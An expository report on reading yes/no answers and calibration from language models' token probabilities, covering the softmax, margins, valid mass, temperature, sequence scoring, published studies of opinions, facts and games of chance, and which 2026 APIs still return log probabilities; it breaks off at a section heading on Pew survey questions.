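# Reading yes/no answers about facts and values from a language model's token probabilities

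## How a yes/no answer is read from token probabilities

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and appends it. A chatbot produces a reply by repeating this step many times. To find out whether a model treats a statement as true or agrees with an opinion, people normally ask it and read the reply.

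Researchers often ask a model a yes/no question and compare the scores of "Yes" and "No" at the first position of the reply, before the model has written anything. This method, called first-token reading, gives a number rather than a word. Researchers have used such numbers to study factual knowledge, political opinions, moral values and logical consistency. How far to trust the numbers depends on whether they are reliable and on what they measure. A reliable number stays similar when the question is reworded and matches what the model goes on to write. Separately, a high score for "Yes" might reflect something like a belief, or only a general tendency to produce that word.

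Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put 4,407 short statements to 35 models and 2,046 people in the United States. One statement was "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and nearly half of its human raters disagreed with it. For each statement, the researchers asked whether the respondent agreed and whether most other people would. People chose an answer, while for most of the models the researchers took the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

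### From scores to probabilities

The raw score of a token is its logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, often more than a hundred thousand tokens. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1.0, and the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because the factor e¹⁰ cancels.

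The software usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Before applying the softmax, the software divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. As T approaches 0, the model almost always writes the most probable token. Nguyen and colleagues kept T at 1.0 to measure the models in their default setting, and they accept that another value might bring the probabilities closer to human frequencies.

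### From the question to the number

The prompt has to be worded so that the first token of the reply is the answer. Nguyen and colleagues designed their prompts so that a reply should open with a definite "yes" or "no", and they put each question in a fresh chat so that no earlier answer could influence it. In *What do your logits know?*, an Apple study of models that take images as well as text, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked whether a given object was in a picture and added "Reply in one word".

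The researcher then runs the model once on the prompt, up to and including the marker that opens the model's turn. This pass yields the logits for the next token without generating any text.

The next step is to collect the tokens that count as each answer. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are separate entries in the vocabulary, and so is "Yes" with a space in front of it, because most vocabularies attach a space to the word that follows it. The probability tends to go to the form with the space after a prompt that ends in "Answer:", but to the form without it at the start of a chat turn. A researcher who looks up the wrong form compares two tokens that the model would almost never write. The comparison of scoring methods on surveys of values and voting, later in this report, measures the effect of this mistake. It is safer to gather every form, as Fedzechkina and colleagues did in one of their conditions.

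Finally the researcher adds up the probabilities of all forms of "Yes" to get P(yes), does the same for P(no), and rescales the two so that they sum to 1:

reading = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, use the same rescaling to test logical reasoning in small models. When an answer takes more than one token, they use sequence scoring, which adds the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a longer answer tends to score lower simply because it has more factors below 1. The problem mostly doesn't affect "Yes" and "No", which are single tokens in most vocabularies.

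The margin puts the same comparison on an open-ended scale. For one form of each word it is

margin = z(Yes) − z(No)

The softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, so the total drops out of their ratio:

p(Yes) / p(No) = exp(z(Yes)) / exp(z(No)) = exp(margin)

The margin equals ln(p(Yes) / p(No)), the log-odds of Yes. A margin of 0 is an even split, and the reading is 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)). Commercial interfaces return log probabilities rather than logits, but subtracting the log probability of No from that of Yes gives the same margin. Temperature divides the margin by T, so a margin of 1.39 gives a reading of 0.80 at T = 1, 0.67 at T = 2 and 0.94 at T = 0.5. Changing the temperature changes how strong the answer appears, but not which answer leads or how the questions rank by margin.

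### A worked example, and the half that goes missing

Suppose a model gives these probabilities at the first position: "Yes" 0.30, "yes" 0.10, "No" 0.08, "no" 0.02, and "As" 0.50. In a chatbot, "As" often starts a refusal ("As an AI…"). The forms of "Yes" sum to 0.40 and the forms of "No" to 0.10, so the reading is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80, and the log-odds are ln(0.40 / 0.10) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

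Another way to combine the forms is to average their logits. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies which components inside a model produce its verdict that a statement is true or false. It defines a "verdict margin" as the average logit of one set of answer tokens minus the average logit of the opposite set. Averaging suits that work because a component's contributions to several logits can simply be added. In the example above, averaging gives nearly the same result as summing, with a margin of 1.47 and a reading of 0.81. But averaging can turn a yes into a no when one spelling is rare. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.399 and "yes" 0.001, the summed reading is still 0.80, while the averaged margin drops to −0.69, a reading of 0.33. Summing is therefore better for finding out which answer the model leans towards.

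Either way, the 0.80 is calculated from only half of the model's probability. The share on accepted answer tokens, here 0.50, is called the valid mass. Rescaling hides it, so a model with 0.0004 on "Yes" and 0.0001 on "No" would also get 0.80. In the example, the most probable single token is "As", so at a temperature near 0 the written answer would begin with "As" every time and would probably be a refusal. Researchers would then record that the model declines to answer if they read the text, but that it agrees if they read the probabilities.

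The first token also doesn't determine the rest of the reply. "As" might begin "As of last year, yes", and "No" might begin "No one knows". A low valid mass is best taken as a sign that the prompt didn't limit the reply to yes or no, and any report of results should include the valid mass next to the reading.

A researcher can force a yes/no answer by raising the logits of both tokens. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting called logit bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Adding the same large number to "Yes" and "No" would push the valid mass to almost 1 without changing the margin between them. Refusals would disappear from the data, even though the model would still be just as likely to refuse without the bias.

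### Ranking and offset

In a second example, the model answers whether each of six statements is true. Three are true and three are false, and the answers have the following margins.

| Statement | Margin | Reading for "Yes" | Margin minus 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5.1 | 0.994 | 0.9 |
| True | 4.8 | 0.992 | 0.6 |
| True | 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.2 |
| False | 4.0 | 0.982 | −0.2 |
| False | 3.7 | 0.976 | −0.5 |
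| False | 3.1 | 0.957 | −1.1 |

Every margin is well above 0, so the model answers "Yes" to all six statements and is right about three, the accuracy expected from guessing. But each true statement has a higher margin than each false one, so a threshold of 4.2 instead of 0 classifies all six correctly. The usual measure of this separation is AUC, the share of true–false pairs in which the true statement has the higher margin. Here it is nine out of nine, or 1. Swapping the margins 4.4 and 4.0 would lower it to eight out of nine, or 0.89, and a model whose margins were unrelated to truth would have an AUC near 0.5.

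The margins in the table have an offset, which means they are all shifted towards one answer regardless of the question. Using the logit bias setting to add 4.2 to "Yes" alone would produce the same offset in a model whose margins were those in the last column. A model can therefore rank the questions correctly by margin and still get many answers wrong. A researcher who reports only the share of correct answers would dismiss this model, and one who reports only AUC would miss that it answers "Yes" to everything. An experiment on a logic test, described later, measured an offset in a real model.

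But choosing the threshold of 4.2 required knowing which statements were true. With real data, a researcher has to set the threshold on one group of statements and test it on another, and needs an answer key for both. Such a key exists for facts but not for questions about abortion or immigration. A researcher therefore can't tell from a high margin on a single opinion question how much is due to the content and how much to the offset, and has to look for the offset in other ways, such as asking the question the other way round.

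### What the reading adds to asking many times

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If every reply begins with one of the two words, the share of each answer converges on the reading as the number of samples grows. Nguyen and colleagues treat the two methods as interchangeable, and they sampled repeatedly wherever they could not get probabilities. But sampling takes more computation and is less precise. At a true rate of 0.80, a hundred samples give a standard error of four percentage points. The fourth and third rows of the table have readings of 0.982 and 0.988, and it would take roughly 3,500 samples of each statement for the expected gap to reach two standard errors. Reading the probabilities directly takes one pass per statement and has no sampling noise.

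A graded answer is especially useful when a model's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in many models, whereas the people they surveyed were far more divided. They suspect it comes from the later stages of training, in which developers tune a model to follow instructions and to please human raters. Margins make the differences between such extreme probabilities easier to see. A probability of 0.99 becomes a margin of 4.6, and 0.999 becomes 6.9.

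Mohammad and Hasan say that the method is reproducible and low-cost, and that it gives a more faithful picture of a model's beliefs than sampled text does. The first two advantages follow from the arithmetic, at least for a model that runs on the researcher's own machine. The claim about beliefs needs separate evidence, because a reading of 0.80 means only that, if the model opens with "Yes" or "No" at the temperature used, there is an 80% chance that the word is "Yes".

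Nguyen and colleagues also read the probability as a share of people, so 0.80 stands for a simulated population in which 80% agree. They acknowledge that no theory supports this step and justify it by its empirical success, which was modest in their own data. They scored each statement by how strongly a population agreed on it and how well members of that population predicted the agreement. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample.

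The probability of "yes" depends on both the statement and the question asked about it. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 assigned "yes" a probability of 0.95 when asked whether it agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", but 0.40 when asked whether most other people would agree. Of the people who rated the statement, 86% agreed with it and 95% expected others to agree.

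### Prompting, examples and probes

People use "in-context prompting" for two different practices, which can make comparisons with this method confusing. Some mean putting the question in the prompt and reading the model's written answer. Others mean few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples with their answers before the real question. Few-shot prompting can be combined with first-token reading, since it changes the prompt and the researcher can still take either the probabilities or the text afterwards. Examples that all end in a bare "Yes" or "No" will usually raise the valid mass, because they show the model the expected format. They may also introduce their own offset if most of them have the same answer.

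A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the truth of a statement, from the network's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers at each layer from which the network eventually computes the scores for the next token. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the written answer, the logits and the hidden states in three models. The written answer carries one bit, the "Yes" and "No" logits can carry slightly more, and the hidden states carry the most. Probes recovered almost everything about a picture from the hidden states, including the colours of objects that no question had mentioned. The two top logits held mainly information that could alter the answer, such as how much visual noise the researchers had added. In this case, the margin between the logits therefore reflects the quality of the evidence, which the written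 answer leaves out. The same researchers stress that a successful probe shows that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to answer.

### Who can take the reading at the end of 2026

For open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can see the logit of every token. Nguyen and colleagues used this method for 25 of their 35 models. Users access a commercial model through an interface, and the provider decides what information they receive. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers could see up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position. For Gemini, Claude 3, Mistral-Large and GPT-5, they had to use repeated sampling instead.

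A list of the 20 most probable tokens is generally enough when both answers are reasonably likely. When the model is very sure of "Yes", "No" can drop off the list, and the researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token shown. If "Yes" has probability 0.97 and the twentieth token has 0.0001, the margin for those two forms is at least 9.2, but its exact value is unknown. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this situation and replaced each missing value with the lowest visible one. This is workable, but it reduces the differences among the most confident answers.

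OpenAI still gives 20 as the maximum number of alternatives per position and warns that the interface may return fewer. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide to the GPT-6 family, describes a more important restriction for its newest models. These are reasoning models, which can write out their working before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. Unless the effort is "none", developers have to remove the request for token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so the method cannot be used with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, though it is still wise to send a trial request first. Results should also be labelled with the effort setting, because Terra, for example, defaults to "medium" and a developer has to switch it to "none" to get a reading. The restriction predates GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs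 support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that the GPT-5 series gives, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

Older models are a fallback, but fewer of them will be available. OpenAI still lists GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which answer without a reasoning stage. It has announced that it will shut down GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 23 October 2026.

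Google has also moved away from returning log probabilities. Its guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows how to retrieve them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer returned them. A reply said this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". Another developer, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that worked at first but later returned an error. The reply to J_Kvt covers only the 3.X generation, so it doesn't establish what Gemini 4 returns. The 2.5 generation may not remain an alternative for long. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google announced model deprecations on 1 December 2026, along with automatic routing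 for its Gemini 2.5 models. In practice, first-token reading is now mostly limited to open-weight models and smaller or older commercial ones.

Reasoning also changes where the probability is read. OpenAI defines the log probabilities in its interface as those of the tokens in the message content, which is the visible answer. A reasoning model produces its first answer token after its reasoning, which has often already stated the conclusion. The probability at that position therefore depends on the one chain of reasoning that came before it. For example, the reasoning might end in favour of yes in seven runs out of ten, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.99, and in favour of no in the other three, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.01. The model's overall rate of "Yes" is the average, about 0.70, but no single run gives a number near that. To estimate the overall rate, a researcher has to run the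 reasoning many times and average the results, which brings back the sampling noise and extra computation that the method was supposed to avoid. With an open-weight model, a researcher can also close the reasoning stage before it begins and read the probability of the first answer token. This gives an exact number again, but for the answer the model would give without working through the question.

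## Scoring a statement's own probability, and asking the model whether it is true

First-token reading requires the model to interpret a question about a statement and answer it in one word. In an older method, the researcher gives the model only the statement and adds up the log probabilities of its tokens, which is sequence scoring applied to a whole sentence. The total measures how likely the model would be to write that sentence.

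Two early studies seem to favour different methods. In a 2023 study of grammar and word choice, the probability a model gave to the words themselves was usually a better guide to what it had learned than its answers to questions. In a 2022 study of trivia, arithmetic and programming, researchers asked models whether an answer was true, and the probability of "True" was a good guide to whether the answer was right.

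### The probability of the words themselves

After reading "The keys to the cabinet", a model gives some probability to "are" and some to "is", and a researcher can read both from the logits. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call this the direct method and compare it with quoting the same words in a prompt and asking the model about them.

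They used four tasks, which move step by step away from plain next-word prediction.

| Task | Material | Direct method | Question to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences, 222 news openings | Probability of the real last word | Which word comes next? |
| Compare two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which word is more probable | Which of these two words is more likely? |
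| Judge one sentence | 735 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence | Which sentence is more probable | Is this a good sentence of English, yes or no? |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same comparison | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2? |

Each question came in three formats. In the word-prediction task, the simple format asked which word was most likely to come next and then gave the unfinished sentence, so that the model's answer also continued the sentence. The second format turned the question into an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant". The third gave the unfinished sentence, then the question, then "Answer:", which put the most text between the sentence and the model's answer. None of the prompts included worked examples.

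Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The direct method gave the best result in nearly every comparison. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. Hu and Levy also correlated the two kinds of measurement item by item. The correlation was weaker for tasks less like word prediction, and for formats that put the answer farther from the quoted words.

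The third task is closest to this report's subject because it uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Every model that performed above chance did worse on it than on choosing between two sentences. Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Hu and Levy counted a yes/no judgement as correct if the more probable word was the right one, so a strong offset towards "Yes" could lower the score to 50% however well the margins ranked the sentences. The direct method avoided this problem because it only compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair. A fairer test would have compared the two margins within each pair.

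Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They don't claim that the direct method is always more accurate. In a small trial in Mandarin Chinese, GPT-3.5 picked the better of two sentences 60% of the time by direct probability and 80% of the time when the researchers asked it. They suggest that a model optimised for English may need some Chinese text in front of a sentence to score it well.

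### Why a question costs small models more

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed from developmental psychology the idea of task demands, which are requirements a test imposes beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. A question about a sentence also makes demands on a language model, which has to interpret the question while keeping track of the sentence.

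If this explanation is right, the gap between the two methods should be widest in the weakest models. Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models, which are trained only to predict text, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One task was to predict the last word of a passage that makes sense only as a whole, and another was to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair. In both, the gap narrowed as models grew. The effect was clear for word prediction (p = 0.005) and only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). The grammar pattern did not hold for OLMo or for the Pythia family, which had far less training data than the others. When asked which sentence was better, both families answered close to chance at every size, so there was little room for a trend.

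The researchers also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. Its direct word predictions soon levelled off at a high value, while its answers to the question kept improving more slowly. The model therefore learned to predict the words earlier than it learned to answer a question about them.

Hu and Frank also gave the models number puzzles and either let them write a solution or compared the probabilities they assigned to a fixed set of options. Comparing options gave better results, and the advantage was again larger in smaller models. On a set of trick questions, the same trend was not statistically significant.

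When a small model gives a poor yes/no reading, the researcher should check whether it can handle the question format at all, for instance by testing it on statements with obvious answers.

### Asking for the probability of "True"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examines whether a model can tell which of its own answers are right. The study used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

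The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. The researchers then put the question and the answer into a new prompt, labeled "Question" and "Proposed Answer", and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. The prompt ends with "The proposed answer is:", and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A) as the continuation. This is first-token reading with letters in place of "Yes" and "No".

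The researchers tested this on answers written by people before trying it on the models' own answers. They took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and paired each question once with the correct answer and once with a random wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated: when it gave a probability of about 70%, about 70% of those answers were right. It was overconfident only near 0% and 100%.

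A model's own answers are harder for it to judge because a wrong answer it has just produced is one that was plausible to the model, while a random wrong option is often absurd. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. The model also has no explicit information about whether it wrote the proposed answer.

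Kadavath and colleagues tested self-evaluation on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics and programming. With a fixed prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model separated its right answers from its wrong ones quite well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. In arithmetic, for example, nearly all answers, including wrong ones, received a P(True) above 0.5. The previous section described this pattern of good ranking with an offset.

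Two changes to the prompt helped. One was to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was right. For a question about the third president, the model was shown James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, then asked whether "James Monroe" was right. The list includes alternatives the model might otherwise not take into account, and repetition shows which answers it tends to give more often. Performance improved significantly on tasks with short answers, but less in mathematics and programming, where each sample is a long solution.

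The researchers also changed the few-shot examples, replacing the six in the fixed prompt, which they had written themselves, with twenty from the same test as the question. More examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well the model ranked right answers above wrong ones. A plausible reason is that examples from the same test show the model how often answers there are correct, which would move the offset (a later section on a logic test measures such a shift). If so, a researcher who only needs a ranking gains little from the extra examples.

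Larger models were generally better calibrated and better at judging their own answers. When the researchers kept only answers with P(True) above 0.5, accuracy rose well above the overall rate, and this gain grew with model size. On the harder tests, however, the small models got almost everything wrong, so they could look well calibrated just by giving every answer a low probability.

When the researchers replaced the last option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the largest model tended not to choose that option, and worked examples in the prompt didn't fix this, so a model that is well calibrated in one format may not be in another.

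The last experiment used models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of replies that people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated, with probabilities too close to 0 and 1, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a yes/no question, this would change a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

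### Why the two results do not conflict

Hu and Levy measured knowledge of language. Whether "are" is likely to follow "The keys to the cabinet" depends on the model's own next-word probabilities, so the obvious method is to read them directly. Grammar is less directly tied to those probabilities, but the sentences in each of their pairs differ only in one critical feature, such as "has" against "have", so most other influences on the total probability cancel when the researcher compares the two.

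A sentence's probability depends on many things besides whether it is true, most obviously its length. Suppose each token has an average log probability of −3. A true sentence of 12 tokens then scores −36 and a false one of 8 tokens scores −24, so the false sentence is e¹², or about 160,000, times as probable. Kadavath and colleagues tried to predict whether a model's answer was correct from the probability the model had given it. They averaged the log probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, because harder programming problems need longer solutions and a sum would partly have measured length.

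Averaging doesn't remove the effects of word frequency and style. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct answers to the same question but have very different probabilities. People also tend to leave out what everyone knows. Language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Asking the model whether a statement is true avoids most of these problems. The researcher compares the same two words every time, so their length and frequency don't vary between statements. A constant bias toward one word shifts every score by the same amount. However, the model has to understand the question, and small models are the most likely to fail at that.

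Comparing the sentences' own probabilities is usually better for studying grammar or word choice in closely matched pairs. Asking the model makes more sense when a researcher wants to know whether it treats a single statement as true, because there is no matched sentence to cancel the effects of wording. If a true statement has a matched false version ("The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney"), a researcher can use both methods and see whether they agree, although "Sydney" may still gain probability from being the more common word.

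### The next word, the best reply or the state of the world

P(True) may be well calibrated in some models, but it is still a probability over tokens. In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for ICML 2026, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that people confuse three different quantities when they interpret such probabilities.

The first is how often a word would come next in a text like the prompt, which a base model learns to estimate. The second is which reply is best. A model tuned to give good answers is rewarded for each reply separately, so it does best by always giving the reply with the highest expected score. The third is how likely something is to be the case in the world.

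The three can differ for a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Writers may mention heads more often than that for reasons unrelated to any coin, so the probability of "heads" as the next word in ordinary text about coin tosses might be 0.7. A model asked to predict the toss does best by giving "heads" a probability of 1, because always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time, while answering "heads" in only 60% of replies is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

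Wagner and Abend express this as a sum over the rules that a speaker might use to turn a belief into a reply:

P(reply) = Σ P(rule) × P(the rule produces this reply, given the belief)

Suppose a speaker believes that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. The speaker could always name the likelier side, or name each side in proportion to its chance. If both rules have equal weight, the probability of "heads" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. A speaker who believes the chance is 0.8 and uses only the second rule would also give 0.80, so no one can recover the belief from the number alone. The number would equal the actual chance of heads if the belief were correct and the speaker replied in proportion to it, but Wagner and Abend see little reason to expect either.

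Wagner and Abend use this argument against Hu and Levy, who wrote that a perfect model "should have identical probability distributions over the next word" whether it continues a sentence or answers a question about it. They argue that the question is about the single most likely word, so a perfect model would put nearly all its probability on that word when answering. They conclude that the two distributions should differ, and that a gap between them doesn't indicate a deficiency in the model.

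This objection explains part of the evidence. In the word-prediction task, Hu and Levy scored models by the log probability of the word the writer had used. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one word scores very badly whenever the writer chose another, even if the model's word was a sensible answer. But the objection doesn't explain why models chose the wrong sentence more often when they had to answer a question. A perfect answerer with the same knowledge would give more extreme probabilities but would still favour the right sentence. The objection also doesn't predict Hu and Frank's finding that the gap shrinks in larger models.

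Wagner and Abend also distinguish what people say from what is true. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% said that the Earth is flat and another 10% were unsure. A model that matched these shares would wrongly answer that the Earth is flat about one time in ten. For a survey of opinion, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues, the share of people who agree is the right target, but internet text is not a representative sample of the population, and it overrepresents the people who write most.

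### Dice, cards and marbles

Games of chance are a convenient test because the correct probabilities are known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten short instructions, such as to flip a coin, roll a die or pick a playing card, and told them to reply only with the result. In a second version, they added that the coin or die was fair, or that the choice should be random. They ran each version five times on each model and recorded the token probabilities.

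Every reply was a valid outcome, but the probabilities were far from those of a fair game. Both models output "heads" for all ten coin flips and a four for all ten dice. The table gives the average probability of the outcome that each model output.

| Instruction | Fair chance | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, told fair or random | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, told fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
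| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |

Asking for a random choice usually moved GPT-4.1's probabilities closer to the fair values, but they were still rarely near them. It sometimes moved DeepSeek's further away. For example, DeepSeek's probability for the card it chose, usually the seven of hearts, rose from 0.6 to 0.994. In ordinary conversation, both models could explain the correct probabilities.

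The figures cover only the outcomes that the models chose, which tend to be the ones with high probabilities. The DeepSeek die result is puzzling. If the model gave "four" a probability of about 0.3, it should produce five fours in a row well under 1% of the time, yet it did so in the plain version. The service may have sampled from different probabilities than the ones it reported. The coin results don't depend on these details, because a probability of 0.999 for heads is wrong however one averages it.

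The experiment is good evidence for Wagner and Abend's argument that the probability of a token need not be the probability of the event it names. But a request to flip a coin is not a question about a fact, and "heads" is an acceptable reply to any single request. The result is therefore little evidence about whether P(True) for a historical claim tracks the model's uncertainty.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that question by putting the numbers in the prompt. In one problem, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to complete the sentence with a colour. The probability of "red" should be 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

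This is what one would expect from a model that gives its best guess, since red is very slightly more likely. But the researchers had prompted the tuned models to match their probabilities to the numbers, and under that instruction choosing red every time is no longer the best reply. Other models made mistakes that giving a best guess doesn't explain. GPT-4o mini often chose whichever colour came first in the prompt, regardless of the numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B tended to choose the second. A token probability can therefore reflect a word's position in the prompt, as well as the three things in Wagner and Abend's account.

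Lovering and colleagues also checked the valid mass before interpreting any probabilities. In the marble problems, the open base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the listed colours, while the tuned versions of the same models put 54% to 100% on them. Tuning made the models more likely to answer in the expected form, but it also concentrated their answers too much on one option.

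### When token probabilities do track the truth

Wagner and Abend argue from what ideal speakers would do and run no experiments. They cite the common finding that tuned models are overconfident, which fits their account. But there is evidence that token probabilities can be good estimates of whether an answer is right, particularly in base models.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from four families on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question and had another model group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step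 before answering. Models tuned by reinforcement learning were not reliably calibrated in any format.

The researchers explain the good calibration by how base models are trained. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. If a model answers a set of two-answer questions and gives the answer it ranks higher a probability of 0.7, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or about 0.696. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to about 0.673. Training should make this easy improvement if the model can estimate from the start how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is difficult when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning that the model has yet to write. A bare "Yes" or "No" meets the condition because the probability of the first token is the probability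 of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved one step of this explanation in full and have weaker proofs and experiments for the rest.

Their result limits Wagner and Abend's claim but doesn't refute it. Where the text that follows a question usually gives the correct answer, predicting the text and estimating the truth are nearly the same task. Wagner and Abend accept that the two coincide when the training text consists of faithful reports, but doubt that this is common. It seems to be common enough in trivia and school mathematics. On subjects where many writers are wrong or leave out the obvious, a base model could be perfectly calibrated to the text and still be wrong about the world. Kadavath and colleagues similarly concede that their analysis doesn't distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say".

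Wagner and Abend also list Kadavath and colleagues among the studies that treat output probabilities as confidence, and they say these studies generally found poor calibration. But Kadavath and colleagues found that the large base models of 2022 were well calibrated when given suitable prompts. On the strict version of the argument, a model asked to choose between "True" and "False" should put all its probability on the likelier option. The 52-billion-parameter model instead gave intermediate probabilities that matched how often it was right.

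Preference training pushed probabilities towards the extremes, which is closer to what Wagner and Abend predict. But the success of a single temperature setting shows that the model had not moved all its probability to the best reply. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the margins, so the margins must still have contained information about which answers were doubtful. A researcher can often use a tuned model's margins to rank statements, but should check its probabilities against known answers before taking 0.99 to mean a 99% chance of being right. The temperature of 2.5 came from one kind of model in 2022, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a model from 2026.

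### Asking for a number instead

Wagner and Abend propose asking the model to state a probability in its reply, such as "60% heads", which they call second-order prediction. They reason that the best reply to a request for a probability is the probability itself, so aiming for good replies no longer leads a model to exaggerate. The abstract in the ICML programme, *Position: Express Your Doubts*, calls this "the only theoretically sound method", while the full paper's abstract calls it "a theoretically sound method". The second, more cautious wording fits the argument better, because Wagner and Abend describe conditions under which token probabilities would be correct.

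The proposal has some support for tuned models. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 comparison by Tian and colleagues in which probabilities that models stated in words were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities were often poor in other work, but they think better training can fix this.

Asking for a stated probability brings back the difficulty measured by Hu and Levy and by Hu and Frank. The model has to interpret a question about its own uncertainty and express the answer as a number, which is further from next-word prediction than choosing between "True" and "False". Kadavath and colleagues tried something similar when they trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. In one version, the model output its confidence in steps of 10%. Early experiments did not show the large benefits they had hoped for from worked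 examples, so they switched to a small extra output trained to give the probability directly. This is close to the probes that a later section compares with P(True). Stated numbers are also coarser than margins, because two statements that both get "90%" are left unranked.

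## Opinions read from Pew survey questions, checked against written answers

Opinion surveys have no answer key, but researchers can compare a model's token probabilities with people's answers to the same questions or with the model's own written answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares the probabilities with people's answers to questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses some of the same questions to compare the probabilities with written answers. In the worst case it reports, the written answer differed from the one read from the first token's probabilities about two times out of three.

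### From a survey question to an opinion distribution

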